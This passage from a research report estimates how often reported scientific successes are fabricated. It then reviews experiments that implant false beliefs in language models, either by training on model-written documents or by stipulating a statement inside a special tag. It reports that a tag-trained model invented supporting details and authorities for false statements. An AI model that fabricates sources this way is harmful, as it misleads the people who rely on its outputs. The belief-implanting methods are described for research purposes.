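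Counting only proven cases gives much lower rates. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* found 299 systematic reviews that cited retracted mill articles, a rate of 0.15%. This rate doesn't measure how many reviews cite undetected mill articles. A study of about 20.7 million biomedical abstracts found 11,756 retracted papers, or 0.06%, though journals also retract papers for honest mistakes.

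Most fake papers in a predictor's training text look like ordinary ones. If the predictor relied on retractions alone, its estimate of f could be far too low, and it would then infer an honest laboratory too often. A very capable predictor might instead recognise patterns typical of paper mills and arrive at a more realistic estimate.

#### From a published rate to f

The 5.8% is a share of published papers, whereas f is a share of attempts. If a share s of reported successes are fake, rearranging the formula from the first section gives:

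f = p × s / (1 − s)

Suppose half of all honest projects produce a publishable result, so p is 0.5 for that easy target. With s = 0.058, f is about 0.03. That f covers every kind of fake result, but the user needs f for one particular claim. If one fake in six made exactly the electrolyte claim, f would be 0.005, the figure used throughout this report. If one in 100 did, f would be 0.0003. Both calculations apply a biomedical rate to a battery laboratory.

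The fabrication rate among spectacular claims may be very different from the overall rate. Suppose 2% of all papers are fake and 1% of honest papers make a spectacular claim. If 5% of fake papers make one, about 9% of spectacular papers are fake. If fabricators prefer to avoid attention and only 0.1% of their papers are spectacular, about 0.2% of spectacular papers are fake. A founder trying to impress investors might fit the first case, but paper mills seem to fit the second better, since the cancer study describes their papers as often generic and poorly written.

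These rates also leave out honest errors, which f includes. They describe human conduct, so they don't give f for a laboratory where AI agents run the tests and write up the results.

### Whether models discount implausible statements

p matters only if the predictor treats an improbable success differently from a routine one. No experiment above tests this directly with laboratory reports, but researchers have studied how readily models accept false statements of varying plausibility. They say a model "believes" a statement if it behaves as if the statement were true.

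Slocum and colleagues compared four groups of false statements. The most absurd statements contradicted basic knowledge, for example by claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Subtler ones made plausible technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The other two groups described invented events from before and after the end of Llama's training data. For each statement, they had a model write about 40,000 varied documents that treated it as true, then trained Llama on them.

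The training worked well for plausible statements. The model used them in related tasks and usually defended them when a second model argued against them. The model's belief in absurd statements was less robust. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Absurd statements also needed more varied training documents. Belief in one fell from 80% to 50% when the model trained for the same number of steps on 2,000 documents instead of 40,000.

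This is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule, since a less plausible statement should need stronger evidence. But the documents were not independent, because one model had written them all from a single description. An ideal predictor that recognised this would have given them little more weight than one document. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents also made little difference, unlike in some experiments on source labels.

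The electrolyte claim is most like the technical falsehoods. It contradicts no well-known law, and only a specialist could say why it is unlikely. A model might reject the claim that a battery gains capacity with use but accept the claim that one lasts 5,000 cycles, and a sensible fabricator would make the second claim.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports a result that seems to conflict with this. It measured belief from the internal activity of two smaller Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Among statements related to the trained falsehood, those with very low or very high initial probabilities changed more than those in the middle. However, Slocum and colleagues tested whether the trained statement itself held up under pressure, while this experiment measured how much the probabilities of related statements changed. A statement that starts near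 zero also has more room to rise. The measure looks doubtful too, because it gave a supposedly absurd claim, the discovery of a new dwarf planet, a probability of 0.94 in the 3-billion-parameter model before any training.

#### False statements in a prompt

A user writing a conditional usually puts the claim in a prompt rather than training the model on it. Slocum and colleagues also tested prompting, using the most effective of 20 prompts that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The prompted model applied the false statement in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. So a model can write fluently from a premise it treats as doubtful, and a fluent battery report is no evidence that the predictor has inferred a real success.

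Sutradhar and Roger looked for such doubt inside Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They translated its internal activity into words and measured how strongly terms such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. These terms appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false statement than when it contained none. In contrast, Slocum and colleagues had earlier used simpler measurements and found that falsehoods given in a prompt mostly resembled true statements unless they were absurd.

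Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model to accept any statement inside a special tag. Each training document followed a tag containing a statement that the document treated as true. They tested the model on false statements it had never seen. The share of answers that used the statement without attributing it to the prompt rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 statements, and to 86% after 10,000. The internal signs of doubt almost disappeared, though the model still abandoned the statement under pressure more often than a model trained on that specific statement.

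With such a tag, a user might be able to stipulate that the electrolyte works, whereas an ordinary prompt can stipulate only that someone reported that it works. If this succeeded, the predictor would have no reason to infer that the report was forged. But the training documents were invented, and the trained model made up supporting details and authorities for the false statements. Given a tag saying that the electrolyte lasts 5,000 cycles, the predictor could describe a laboratory where the test really succeeded and still make up the recipe.
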